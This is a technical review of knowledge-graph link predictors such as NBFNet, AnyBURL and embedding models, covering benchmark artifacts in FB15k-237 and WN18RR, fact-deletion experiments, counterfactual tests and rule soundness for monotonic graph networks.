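The training data may explain NBFNet's response with the option off. If the estimate of 38% for the test set also holds for the training set, more than a third of the true facts have another direct link that stays visible. Toutanova and Chen report that only about 0.1% of random entity pairs are linked. Corrupted facts involve linked entities more often than that, because one of their two entities comes from a real fact, but still far less often than true facts do. A network trained on such data should treat almost any direct link as strong evidence that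 a fact is true. In the test set, a direct link always points to a wrong answer, which would explain why NBFNet's MRR on the original graph is 0.045 lower with the option off.

### Should the option be on?

Zhu and colleagues hid direct links to make NBFNet learn longer paths and to prevent overfitting, and they kept this step for A\*Net. Their concern is reasonable, because if one relation nearly duplicates another, a network can answer most training queries in a single step. The loss is then already low, so further training does little to make the network learn from longer paths. Some near-duplicates remain in FB15k-237, because Toutanova and Chen removed only relations with an overlap of at least 97%. Hiding direct links also makes sense for someone who only wants predictions about pairs with no known link, such as a drug and a disease.

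The higher MRR on FB15k-237 is only weak evidence that the option improves the use of longer paths, because the penalty on linked candidates directly raises MRR on this test set. For networks without the option, deleting all linked candidates from their rankings recovers almost all of the difference in MRR, as the next section shows.

The argument against the option is that few real graphs have the regularity NBFNet learns from it. Knowledge graphs have gaps for many reasons. For example, an editor may enter where someone lives but not where they work. With the option on, NBFNet would tend to lower the score of worksIn(bernd, nice) because Bernd lives in Nice. In the artificial graph with the professors, the option made the networks fail on a rule that had no exceptions and that every other model learned.

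Tuning on the benchmark wouldn't reveal this problem. Researchers usually choose training options by their results on the validation set, and Toutanova and Chen removed linked pairs from that set too, so it favours the option for the same reason the test set does. In this way, a pattern in the benchmark can influence a trained network even though the training facts contradict it.

Later work has not settled whether to hide all direct links. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) repeats the original reason for doing so. In ULTRA's code, the option is off by default. The code removes only the fact being learned and the corrupted facts, along with their reversed copies, and the corrupted facts are normally not in the graph anyway. According to a comment in the code, this is meant to make the network "learn non-trivial paths", which is close to the reason Zhu and colleagues gave for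 hiding all direct links. Betz (2025) concludes that it is unclear whether to turn the option on for a new dataset.

An experiment could help a user decide whether to use the option on a particular graph. The user hides a random sample of facts, including facts whose entities have other direct links, and trains the network once with the option and once without it. Separate results for linked and unlinked pairs would show where the option helps and where it hurts. The sample still has to resemble the facts that are really missing, and the user can't fully check that it does.

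## How much of NBFNet's lead over rule-based models do these patterns explain?

On each benchmark, one negative pattern explains roughly half of NBFNet's lead in MRR over a rule-based model. Betz and colleagues estimated this by adding the pattern to the rule-based model and measuring how much of the gap closed. The edits had already shown that NBFNet responds to both patterns, but not how much they matter on the original graphs.

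### A feature for existing hypernyms

The rule-based model is a logistic regression in which every rule is a feature:

p(fact) = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ)

Here xⱼ is 1 if rule j predicts the fact and 0 otherwise, wⱼ is the rule's learned weight, and w₀ is a constant for the relation. As in NBFNet, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the sum to a probability. Head and tail queries have separate weights.

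Allowing negative weights doesn't help much on WN18RR. Betz reports an MRR of 0.500 whether or not they are allowed. None of AnyBURL's rules can express that a candidate already has some other hypernym, so no weight can penalize the candidate for it.

Betz and colleagues therefore added an existence feature z, with its own learned weight β:

p(fact) = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + βz)

For a fact such as hypernym(potato, color), z is 1 if potato has a hypernym in some other fact of the graph. As an invented example, suppose that w₀ is −2, the rules that predict potato add up to 1.8, and the only rule that predicts red is worth 0.8. Without z, potato's sum is −0.2 and red's is −1.2, so potato ranks first. If β is −4 and only potato has another hypernym, potato's sum drops to −4.2 and red ranks first.

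The model learns β from the training graph, treating each fact the rules predict as a true example if it is in the graph and a false one if it isn't. Every word has at most one hypernym, so z is 0 for all the true examples, while many of the false ones involve a word whose real hypernym is in the graph. The learned weight is therefore large and negative.

In a second version, Betz and colleagues added every feature of this type. For each pair of relations, four features record whether the head or tail entity of a scored fact with the first relation appears as the head or tail of some fact with the second. With 11 relations, that makes 4 × 11 × 11 = 484 features.

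| Model on WN18RR | Tail queries | Head queries | All queries | Head queries for hypernym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.532 | 0.476 | 0.504 | 0.129 |
| Rules and the hypernym feature | 0.530 | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.238 |
| Rules and all existence features | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| NBFNet | 0.561 | 0.541 | 0.551 | 0.274 |

NBFNet's overall lead in MRR is 0.047. The hypernym feature closes 0.021 of it, or 45%, and all the features together close 0.030, or 64%. (The percentages in this section are calculated from the MRRs that Betz and colleagues publish.) On head queries for hypernym, the single feature closes 75% of the gap. So a model can gain most of NBFNet's advantage on these queries without learning anything new about which words are broader than others.

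The other 483 features help mainly with tail queries. Betz and colleagues take this improvement as a sign of further negative patterns. But some of these features may have positive weights, so the 64% may include some positive patterns. For instance, a link that only verbs have could raise a verb's score as an answer to a query about verbs.

### A filter for linked candidates

The same approach doesn't work on FB15k-237, because a model can't learn the only-one-link rule from training facts that contradict it. Betz and colleagues instead enforced the rule with a filter. After a model ranks the candidates, the filter deletes every candidate that the training graph already links to the source entity. For worksIn(bernd, ?), it deletes the candidate nice if Bernd lives there.

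The test set contains no linked pairs, so the filter never deletes the correct answer, and the answer's rank can only improve or stay the same. The filter is useful for measuring the pattern's effect, but it isn't a generally better method, because someone who didn't know how Toutanova and Chen had selected the test facts would have no reason to use it.

| Model on FB15k-237 | MRR | MRR with filter | Hits@1 | Hits@1 with filter | Hits@10 | Hits@10 with filter |
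|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.360 | 0.385 | 0.275 | 0.304 | 0.533 | 0.548 |
| NBFNet, remove-one-hop on | 0.416 | 0.417 | 0.324 | 0.325 | 0.596 | 0.597 |
| NBFNet, remove-one-hop off | 0.371 | 0.415 | 0.271 | 0.322 | 0.573 | 0.596 |
| A\*Net, remove-one-hop on | 0.412 | 0.415 | 0.324 | 0.325 | 0.589 | 0.592 |
| A\*Net, remove-one-hop off | 0.370 | 0.411 | 0.276 | 0.324 | 0.562 | 0.583 |

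The filter barely changes NBFNet's results when remove-one-hop is on, which means linked candidates seldom ranked above the correct answer. Turning the option off lowers MRR, but the filter recovers almost all of that loss. The option's benefit on this benchmark therefore seems to come almost entirely from pushing linked candidates down the ranking.

### Why the estimates differ

The pattern's share of NBFNet's lead on FB15k-237 depends heavily on how it is calculated. NBFNet leads the rules by 0.056. Adding the filter to the rules closes 0.025 of this gap, or 45%, while turning off remove-one-hop in NBFNet removes 0.045, or 80%. When both models have the filter, NBFNet still leads by 0.032, more than half of the original gap.

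The estimates differ because linked candidates at the top of a ranking make other differences between models look smaller. Suppose both models rank two linked cities above the correct answer, and among the remaining cities NBFNet ranks the answer first and the rules rank it second. The answer is then third for NBFNet and fourth for the rules, and the reciprocal ranks of 0.33 and 0.25 differ by only 0.08. The filter removes the same two cities from both rankings, so the answer moves up to first for NBFNet and second for the rules, and the difference grows to 0.5. NBFNet gains 0.67 from the filter, while the rules gain only 0.25.

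The real results have the same form. NBFNet trained with the option off leads the rules by only 0.011 without the filter, but by 0.030 with it. NBFNet is also better in some other respect, but on this test set that advantage counts fully only once the filter removes the linked candidates. There is no single correct share of the lead to credit to the pattern, because the share depends on which of the two improvements is counted first.

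Betz and colleagues base their estimate of "approximately half" on how much the rule-based model improves. They call this choice conservative because the negative patterns are the only change to that model. In his thesis, Betz instead writes "more than 50 percent", with slightly different baselines of 0.500 on WN18RR and 0.361 on FB15k-237. On those figures, the hypernym feature closes 49% of the gap and the filter 44%, so only the version with all existence features exceeds half.

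The estimate also depends on the metric. On FB15k-237, the filter closes 59% of the gap in Hits@1 but only 24% in Hits@10. Without remove-one-hop, NBFNet ranks the correct answer first slightly less often than the rules do (27.1% compared with 27.5%), but places it in the top ten more often. Avoiding linked candidates mostly improves the first few places in the ranking, so NBFNet's advantage further down must come largely from something else.

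On the YAGO3-10 benchmark, NBFNet and the rule-based model performed about equally well, so there was little gap to explain. NBFNet therefore doesn't outperform rules in general, despite its lead on the other two benchmarks. Betz and colleagues didn't test whether YAGO3-10 lacks negative patterns that NBFNet could use.

### Unranked candidates and single paths

Anil, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2023) explain NBFNet's lead differently in *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules*. They study the inductive setting, where the test graph contains only new entities, and attribute most of the lead there to two weaknesses in how AnyBURL ranks candidates.

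One weakness is that AnyBURL doesn't rank candidates that no rule predicts. If the correct answer is among them, its position depends on chance. The other is that AnyBURL scores a candidate by its single most confident rule and uses further rules only to break ties. A candidate with ten moderately good paths leading to it therefore ranks below a candidate with one slightly better path.

Anil and colleagues repaired each weakness separately. For the first, they used NBFNet to rank the candidates that no rule predicts and placed these below all the others. For the second, they collected the facts on each candidate's five most confident rule paths and trained CompGCN, a small graph neural network, to score the resulting subgraph. CompGCN uses no other part of the knowledge graph, so a person can still inspect the evidence behind a score.

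They used four versions each of FB15k-237, WN18RR and NELL-995, whose facts come from automatic text extraction. These are the average MRRs over the four versions:

| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | NELL-995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 0.362 | 0.457 | 0.408 |
| NBFNet orders the unranked candidates | 0.404 | 0.466 | 0.445 |
| CompGCN combines the rule paths | 0.403 | 0.586 | 0.393 |
| Both changes | 0.444 | 0.594 | 0.431 |
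| NBFNet alone | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.441 |

Together, the two changes close 76% of the gap on FB15k-237, 97% on WN18RR and 71% on NELL-995. On FB15k-237 they contribute about equally, while on WN18RR nearly all of the improvement comes from combining paths. This is probably because AnyBURL has no candidates for 30.5% of the queries in the first version of FB15k-237, compared with 3.7% in the first version of WN18RR. On NELL-995, combining paths makes the results worse because many of the rules are noise. In one path, for example, the fact that wild animals prey on tigers counts as evidence that tigers are wild animals.

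The first repair is hard to interpret because it uses NBFNet itself. If NBFNet uses negative patterns to order the unranked candidates, the repaired model benefits from those patterns too.

### Do the two explanations compete?

The only-one-link rule can't explain NBFNet's lead on the inductive versions of FB15k-237. Anil and colleagues trained NBFNet with remove-one-hop off because this gave the best results. This is expected, since the test facts in these versions are a random tenth of a graph's facts, and their entities can have other direct links.

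On the standard version of FB15k-237, the two explanations add up. The logistic model already combines all the rules that apply, so Betz and colleagues compared NBFNet with a model in which the second weakness is largely repaired. Betz's results allow a rough breakdown:

| Model on standard FB15k-237 | MRR | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident rule, next rule breaks ties | 0.331 | |
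| Learned weights for all rules | 0.361 | 0.030 |
| Learned weights and the filter | 0.385 | 0.024 |
| NBFNet | 0.416 | 0.031 |

About a third of NBFNet's lead over plain AnyBURL comes from combining rules better, and about another third comes from the negative pattern. The last third is unexplained. Some of it may come from candidates that no rule predicts, which AnyBURL leaves unranked. Learning weights doesn't fix this, because the logistic formula gives all these candidates the same score, σ(w₀).

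The WN18RR results are harder to reconcile. On the standard version, learning weights for all rules raises MRR only from 0.497 to 0.500, whereas CompGCN closes nearly the whole gap on the inductive versions. One difference is that the logistic model sets a rule's feature to 1 whether one path or ten match the rule, while CompGCN receives the paths themselves. The inductive graphs are also smaller, and AnyBURL's rules about particular entities are useless on them.

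CompGCN may also learn part of the only-one-tail rule. If a path reaches potato through potato's own hypernym link, CompGCN can detect the link and lower potato's score. Some of the improvement that Anil and colleagues attribute to combining evidence would then come from the same negative pattern that Betz and colleagues found. To help separate the two effects, one could add the hypernym feature to AnyBURL on the inductive graphs and check how much CompGCN still improves on it.

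Anil and colleagues also tried ranking every candidate that some rule predicts above every candidate that none predicts, with NBFNet ordering the candidates within each group. This raised NBFNet's MRR on all twelve graphs, for example from an average of 0.598 to 0.623 on WN18RR. They conclude that NBFNet tends to learn spurious correlations, which the rules help to correct. The result does show that NBFNet sometimes ranks candidates without any rule support too high. But combining two different models often improves on both, so the correlations behind those mistakes may be real but misleading in particular cases.

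### NBFNet in 2026

NBFNet is still a common baseline in 2026, but its lead depends on the dataset and how researchers split it. *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) trained twelve link predictors, most of them older models, up to 20 times each. NBFNet had the highest average MRR on WN18RR (0.59, excluding test facts about unseen entities) and on FB15k-237 (0.41). On CoDEx-S, a small benchmark from Wikidata, it scored 0.36, lower than six of the seven embedding models. The CoDEx-S runs reused NBFNet's settings for FB15k-237. In the original configuration, those settings include remove-one-hop, so a penalty on linked candidates may have contributed to the low score.

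Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* that AnyBURL beats NBFNet on FB15k-237 (0.413 to 0.392) and on YAGO3-10 (0.461 to 0.368). They split each dataset at random, so these scores can't be compared with scores on the standard splits. A random split of FB15k-237 also lets linked pairs back into the test set, so NBFNet's lead should be smaller there if Betz and colleagues' explanation is right. Khani, Hasheminejad and colleagues (2026) include NBFNet as a baseline in *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, but their comparison is less informative because they rank each correct answer against only 50 random entities. Anil and colleagues found that many methods score almost the same in that setting.

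Méroué and colleagues also compared which queries each model answers correctly on FB15k-237. NBFNet's correct answers differ clearly from those of all the other models, including the rule-based ones. This is consistent with NBFNet using something the others don't, but it doesn't show what that is. Two training runs of NBFNet differ about as much as two different embedding models do, so part of the difference is due to chance. Repeating the comparison with the filter on every model would show how much of the rest comes from linked candidates.

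## What do edits show about link predictors that are not graph neural networks?

Embedding models depend heavily on particular facts, and mined rules are a good way to find these facts. On WN18RR, the embedding model ComplEx lost about 80% of its first-place rankings when it was retrained with one fact deleted per prediction, chosen using such rules. But there is little evidence that embedding models apply rules with two facts in the body, like the birthplace rule.

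### The most influential fact

In the DistMult example from the first section, where citizenOf(anna, france) scores 2.5, the fact cityOf(lyon, france) affects that score only during training, when it helps to adjust the vectors. To measure its influence, a tester has to retrain the model without the fact or adjust the existing vectors.

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, searched for the single fact whose deletion would change a prediction most after retraining. They considered only facts with the same tail as the prediction, which for citizenOf(anna, france) means other facts that end in France. Since retraining once per fact would take too long, they estimated how far France's vector would move and treated all other vectors as fixed:

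change in score ≈ −(1 − φ) × z · M⁻¹z′

z is the product of the vectors for anna and citizenOf, and z′ is the same product for the deleted fact, for example of the vectors for lyon and cityOf. φ is the probability the model gives the deleted fact. The matrix M describes how strongly the training facts about France constrain France's vector.

In the example, z is (2, 0.5). Suppose z′ is (1.6, 1), which gives cityOf(lyon, france) a probability of 0.8. Suppose also that M multiplies by 0.5, so M⁻¹ multiplies by 2. France's vector then moves by −0.2 × 2 × (1.6, 1) = (−0.64, −0.4), and Anna's score falls from 2.5 to about 1.0.

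Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimate by retraining models on two small graphs, deleting one fact at a time. The estimated and true rankings of the facts by influence had rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings.

On the larger YAGO3-10, they summarized the most influential facts as rules. One rule that they found for both DistMult and ConvE, a neural embedding model, is:

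isMarriedTo(X,Z), hasChild(Z,Y) → hasChild(X,Y)

This looks like sensible reasoning about families, but they showed only that deleting the second fact of the body matters. They usually found the marriage nearby, but did not test whether the prediction depends on it too. The France example has the same gap. Its formula has no term for bornIn(anna, lyon), so that fact can matter only through its earlier effect on the vectors.

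### Rules that choose the edit

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) took a more direct approach in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*. They started from a rule, added facts that complete its body for a wrong candidate, and retrained the model. If the model uses the rule, the wrong candidate should rise in the ranking and push the right answer down.

Edits based on the symmetry rule, r(X,Y) → r(Y,X), were the most effective. On WN18RR, they lowered DistMult's MRR on selected test facts from 0.90 to 0.57, compared with 0.86 for random edits near the same entities and 0.85 for edits based on rules with two facts in the body.

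The result for symmetry isn't evidence of a learned rule, because DistMult's formula ignores the order of the two entities. It always gives citizenOf(anna, france) and citizenOf(france, anna) the same score, so training on a reversed fact is the same as training on the fact itself, even for a relation that is never symmetric. Bhardwaj and colleagues also attribute the effect to the scoring formula. They caution that it is hard to infer which rules a model relies on, because nobody has measured which patterns the benchmarks contain.

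In 2022, Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt used mined rules to choose which fact to delete. For each prediction, their method finds the most confident AnyBURL rule that derives it and deletes a fact from the rule's body. If the body has two facts, the method picks one at random. It needs no access to the model. Betz extends the work in his thesis.

They first selected 100 test facts that the model ranked first for both the head and tail query. They then deleted one fact for each, retrained the model once on the reduced graph, and repeated the experiment five times with new test facts. The results for ComplEx are:

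| Deleted before retraining | WN18RR, Hits@1 | WN18RR, MRR | FB15k-237, Hits@1 | FB15k-237, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.773 | 0.853 |
| A random fact about one of the entities | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.810 | 0.873 |
| The fact chosen by a rule | 0.197 | 0.278 | 0.735 | 0.817 |
| The fact chosen by gradients | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.734 | 0.814 |

The last row shows one of several methods from *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021) that use the internals of the trained model. It deletes the fact whose effect on the weights during training is most similar to that of the predicted fact. The rules do almost exactly as well without any information about the model.

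On FB15k-237, most of the drop in Hits@1 comes from retraining rather than the deletions. The selected facts all started with a Hits@1 of 1, and retraining on the unchanged graph (first row) lowers this to 0.773. With the rule-chosen deletions it falls to 0.735, only 0.038 lower.

Betz found another problem in how earlier work measured these effects. After the edit, the evaluation no longer filtered out the deleted facts or the test facts outside the selected sample, so it counted known correct answers as competitors. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, this change alone lowered MRR from 1 to 0.756 with the original model. The complete experiment lowered it to 0.619, so the change in filtering accounted for 64% of the apparent damage. The results in the table use a corrected procedure.

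### Why WN18RR is so fragile

On WN18RR, a single fact often provides most of the evidence for a prediction. For example, one prediction is that the words "breakable" and "break" are related forms. The training graph contains the same fact in reverse, and a symmetry rule with a confidence of 0.92 connects the two. When Betz chose deletions using only rules with one fact in the body and no named entities, ComplEx's Hits@1 fell to 0.225. With only two-fact rules, Hits@1 stayed at 0.970, about the same as with no deletion.

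That doesn't prove that ComplEx ignores two-fact rules. Deletions chosen using such a rule often leave the reversed fact in the graph, and that fact alone may be enough to support the prediction.

Several sets of facts usually support a prediction on FB15k-237. For example, the most confident rule for predicting the nationality of the Japanese voice actress Miyuki Sawashiro is a version of the birthplace rule, with a confidence of 0.76. It uses the facts that she was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan. But the graph also lists her as a Japanese voice actress and as living in Tokyo, and other rules can derive her nationality from these facts. When Betz used rules to choose up to 20 facts to delete per prediction, Hits@1 fell much further than after the same number of random deletions, but less than it did on WN18RR.

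So when deleting the facts selected using rules hurts predictions most, the model depends on those facts, but it may use them differently from the rules. For instance, a model that gives linked words similar vectors, whatever the relation, would also do worse without the link between "break" and "breakable". The random deletions don't control for this, because most of them leave the direct link in place. A better control would change the relation that links the two words and then retrain the model.

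Deletions also test only whether a fact is necessary. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as the smallest set of training facts that changes the prediction's rank as little as possible when the model trains on those facts alone. This definition is awkward for testing rules because the two facts about Sawashiro's birthplace are enough to apply the birthplace rule, but a model could not learn the rule from them without examples of other people.

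### If Paris were in Japan

Zellinger and colleagues based their hypothetical scenarios, such as the one about Elvis Presley's Danish citizenship, on rules that another miner, AMIE3, found in the Wikidata-based CoDEx graphs. One rule in their benchmark, CFKGR, is:

country(X,Y), partOf(Y,Z) → continent(X,Z)

If Paris were in Japan, the rule would imply that it is in Asia, because Japan is part of Asia. Each scenario has 16 yes-or-no questions, which cover its conclusion, three true facts that should still hold, and three corrupted versions of each of these four. The test set for the medium-sized graph, CoDEx-M, has 1,224 scenarios.

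The COULDD method takes a trained embedding model and trains it further on the hypothetical fact, often mixed with randomly chosen training facts. It stops when the model classifies the hypothetical fact as true, or after 20 steps. Each new scenario starts again from the original vectors.

The table gives results on CoDEx-M in percent. "Conclusions" is the share of rule conclusions that the model accepts. "Unchanged" is the F1 score on all other questions, which penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected facts.

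| Model | Conclusions, before | Conclusions, after | Unchanged, before | Unchanged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCAL | 21.6 | 26.2 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| TransE | 23.6 | 26.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| ComplEx | 11.6 | 34.7 | 71.8 | 69.2 |
| ConvE | 13.2 | 17.0 | 61.4 | 56.1 |
| TuckER | 13.2 | 43.7 | 71.0 | 67.0 |
| ChatGPT | – | 52.1 | – | 42.3 |

The update helps ComplEx and TuckER most, but even TuckER rejects more than half of the conclusions. Without hypothetical facts, the same five models accepted 89% to 96% of the true test facts that the rules derive. Zellinger and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the patterns but adapted too little to the new scenario.

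Another possible explanation is that learning that Paris is in Japan makes the vector for Paris more like those of Japanese cities, which the model already places in Asia. The model would then accept that Paris is in Asia without using the fact that Japan is part of Asia. In effect, it would follow a narrower rule about a named country, country(X, japan) → continent(X, asia). One could test this by removing partOf(japan, asia) from the training facts, keeping the continents of Japanese cities, retraining the model and repeating the update. If the model still moves Paris to Asia, it doesn't need the fact that Japan is part of Asia.

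### Conclusions that people reject

Zellinger and colleagues also tested the models against human judgments on 256 scenarios from CoDEx-M. When human labels replaced the rules' conclusions, accuracy on changed facts fell from 43.4% to 34.6% for TuckER and from 37.4% to 29.9% for ComplEx.

The human labels cover 181 rule conclusions, of which people accepted 148 and rejected 33. They also include 14 new facts that the rules did not derive and 14 old facts that people thought would no longer hold. The published accuracies imply that TuckER accepted at least 18 (54%) of the 33 conclusions that people rejected, but at most 61 (41%) of the 148 that people accepted. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the model can distinguish sensible applications of a rule from poor ones. COULDD also kept most of the 14 outdated facts.

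ChatGPT did better on changed facts, scoring 54.0% against the human labels, but it often rejected facts that should have stayed true. In one scenario, the boxer Joe Frazier dies in Moscow, and the question is whether the rapper E-40 is still an actor. ChatGPT answered that this was unlikely because the scenario did not mention E-40's occupation. Zellinger and colleagues suspect that their prompt contributed to such mistakes. For that reason, and because the model was gpt-3.5-turbo from 2023, the result can't be used to judge current language models. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) later studied a similar task with language models trained on an artificial knowledge graph, where the researchers control which facts a model has seen.

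### Work on fact edits in 2026

Adjusting the vectors is faster than retraining, but the two can have different effects. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) studied methods that delete facts from an embedding model by changing its vectors, for example after a person asks for their data to be erased. They deleted 10% of the training facts and then continued training on other true facts, as a user would when the graph grows.

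The models recovered many of the deleted facts. Some of this recovery is ordinary inference, because a model retrained from scratch without these facts also recovers some of them from the rest of the graph. But with TransE on FB15k-237, a model edited with the deletion method GraphDPO regained 0.044 more MRR on the deleted facts than the retrained model did. Fazel and colleagues' own method halved this excess to 0.022. They traced the recovery mainly to the vectors of entities that appear in both the deleted facts and the new training facts, not to the relation vectors. A quick change to the vectors is therefore an unreliable substitute for retraining when measuring what a model would predict without a fact.

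Their figures also fit Betz's finding that facts in FB15k-237 have many supports. Retraining TransE without the deleted facts lowered MRR by only about 0.06 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.17 on the large CoDEx graph.

Models that apply explicit rules avoid these problems. *From Explanations to Interventions* edits past facts so that a predictor of future events predicts a specified alternative. One of its predictors, TLogic, records which rules and facts produced a score. A program can use this record to find a fact that a rule is missing, add it and rerun the unchanged predictor. With at most 32 proposed edits per prediction, using the record raised the success rate by 60 to 83 percentage points on two knowledge graphs with dated facts. TLogic uses rules by design, so the edits aren't needed to establish that it does.

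### What carries over to NBFNet

Deletions chosen by rules are easier to test on NBFNet than on ComplEx, because NBFNet doesn't need to be retrained after each edit. Each prediction can therefore be tested on its own edited graph, whereas Betz had to make 100 deletions at once.

The results themselves don't carry over to NBFNet. DistMult's response to reversed facts comes from its scoring formula, which NBFNet doesn't share. The weak effects of two-fact rules are also a poor guide to NBFNet, which learned chains of more than two facts on artificial graphs. And NBFNet has no stored vector for Paris that could move towards those of Japanese cities.

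Choosing deletions with AnyBURL would also miss the negative patterns, because its rules would never lead to deleting potato's real hypernym to raise the score of hypernym(potato, color).

Zellinger and colleagues did not test a graph neural network, but their scenarios could be used to test one. A tester could add country(paris, japan) to NBFNet's input graph and check whether continent(paris, asia) scores higher, then repeat the test without partOf(japan, asia). If NBFNet uses a rule that combines these two facts, most of the increase should disappear. If the increase remains, the network may be following paths through other Japanese cities that the graph places in Asia.

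## Does any learned rule hold on every possible graph?

Morris and colleagues found no rule that holds on every graph for R-GCN trained in the usual way, even when the network was more than 99% accurate. Networks without negative weights do have such rules, although some are absurd. It is not known whether NBFNet has any.

As in the first section, a rule is sound for a model if, on every possible graph, the model predicts everything the rule derives. A set of rules is complete if, on every possible graph, the rules derive everything the model predicts. A set that is both sound and complete always gives the same answers as the model. Unless stated otherwise, the rules in this section are negation-free, meaning their bodies can require facts to be present but not absent.

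If a model is monotonic, meaning that adding facts never makes it withdraw a prediction, running it on one small graph is often enough to check whether a rule holds on all of the infinitely many possible graphs.

### Testing a rule on its own body

The hand calculation from the section on NBFNet becomes a monotonic model if it stops after two rounds and predicts a fact whenever the value is at least 5. All its weights are positive, so extra facts can only raise values. The test of the birthplace rule has four steps:

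1. Replace the variables X, A and Y with three new entities, x, a and y.
2. Build a graph that contains only the rule's body, bornIn(x, a) and cityOf(a, y).
3. Run the model for citizenOf(x, ?). The weights are 2 for bornIn and 3 for cityOf, so a has the value 2 after round one and y has the value 6 after round two.
4. Compare the result with the cut-off. Since 6 is more than 5, the model predicts citizenOf(x, y), and the rule is sound.

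This test settles whether the rule holds on every graph. If the rule applies to Anna, Lyon and France in another graph, that graph contains bornIn(anna, lyon) and cityOf(lyon, france). The model has no weights for particular entities, so it would give France the same value of 6 from these two facts alone, and the graph's other facts cannot lower that value. With a cut-off of 7, the rule would have failed the test, and the two-fact graph would have been the counterexample.

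The test needs more than one graph if the rule's variables can stand for the same entity. Suppose visited has a weight of 1, and consider this rule:

visited(X,A), cityOf(A,Y), visited(X,B), cityOf(B,Y) → citizenOf(X,Y)

With two different cities, y gets 3 + 3 = 6 and the model predicts the head. But nothing in the rule prevents A and B from being the same city, and then only one path is left, with a value of 3. For models that add up messages, Morris and colleagues therefore run the test once for every way in which the variables can coincide. (Merging entities never removes a path from the body of the birthplace rule, so one graph was enough there.)

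The test can give the wrong answer for a model that isn't monotonic. An example is the model from the first section that subtracts a point for each of a person's other citizenships. It predicts the head on a graph containing only the birthplace rule's body, so the rule passes the test, but David's case showed that the rule is not sound for this model.

### Networks that match their rules exactly

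Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, designed graph neural networks that are always monotonic. Their networks have no negative weights and take the maximum of the incoming messages. Taking the maximum also means that it doesn't matter whether two variables stand for the same entity, so one test graph is enough to check each rule.

They proved that every such network is equivalent to a finite set of rules. In principle, one can find this set by testing every candidate rule up to a certain size, but there are usually too many to test. They therefore extracted only rules with one or two facts in the body. For the first inductive version of FB15k-237, this gave 2,102 rules with one fact and 41,341 with two. For the first version of WN18RR, it gave 19 with one fact and 3 with two. Across all the datasets, these short rules found almost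 as many of the missing facts as the networks did. Many are sensible, such as the rule that if X is Y's sibling, Y is X's sibling.

The networks with this guarantee represent each pair of entities that share a fact as a node, and they can predict relations only for these pairs. They can't predict citizenOf(anna, france) from Anna's birthplace, because no fact mentions both Anna and France. On the standard test set of FB15k-237, where no test pair has a direct link in the training graph, such a network couldn't predict any correct facts. On the first inductive version of the dataset, it found 32.7% of the missing facts. This rose to 74.0% when Tena Cucala and colleagues hid only facts whose entities shared another fact.

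They also tested a weaker requirement than soundness, that the network predict everything a rule derives from the test graph. Of the 2,812 rules AnyBURL produced for this version, 72 were sound for the network and 1,371 met the weaker requirement. The second count presumably includes rules that derive nothing from the test graph, so it overstates the agreement, but it is still much easier to find a rule that holds on one graph than one that holds on all of them.

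*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) removed the restriction to linked pairs. Its networks compute a vector for each entity, and a scoring function like DistMult combines any two of them into a score. DistMult stays monotonic if none of its numbers are negative, because larger inputs then give larger products. TransE can't be made monotonic in this way. It scores a fact by how close the head's vector plus the relation's vector is to the tail's vector, so raising a coordinate of the tail's vector can increase the distance and lower the score.

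The birthplace rule can be sound for such a network only if an absurd rule is also sound. Like R-GCN, the network computes the vectors of a person and a country independently. Suppose it predicts that Anna is French because she was born in Lyon. It must then make the same prediction in a graph where Anna was born in an Italian city and someone else was born in a French one, as long as the two birthplaces look alike, because the vectors for Anna and France are the same in both graphs.

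### Why R-GCN has no sound rules

R-GCN sums messages and can have negative weights. Morris and colleagues used these two properties to simultaneously refute every rule with a given head.

Suppose that a graph contains some rule's body, that the network gives the head a score of 3, and that the cut-off is 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). Now attach a new node to the node being scored, and attach d further nodes to the new one. In the first round, each of the d nodes adds 0.5 to one of the new node's coordinates. In the second round, the network multiplies that coordinate by −0.2 and adds it to the score. The score is now

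3 − 0.2 × 0.5 × d = 3 − 0.1d

With 26 extra nodes, the score is 0.4 and the network no longer predicts the head. The rule still derives it, because the extra nodes don't change its body. A different body might start with a higher score, but a larger d would then stop the prediction too.

It is therefore enough to find one chain of weights that leads to a negative contribution, without looking at the rules. Morris and colleagues call an output coordinate unbounded if it has such a chain. They searched for these chains by trying 1,000 random combinations in each trained network.

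In the link prediction experiments, pairs of entities are nodes, and each pair node connects only to its two entities and to the reversed pair. Attaching an arbitrary new node to a pair node therefore doesn't correspond to adding facts to a knowledge graph. The theorem excludes sound rules about the encoded graph, but extending this to rules about ordinary facts takes a further argument.

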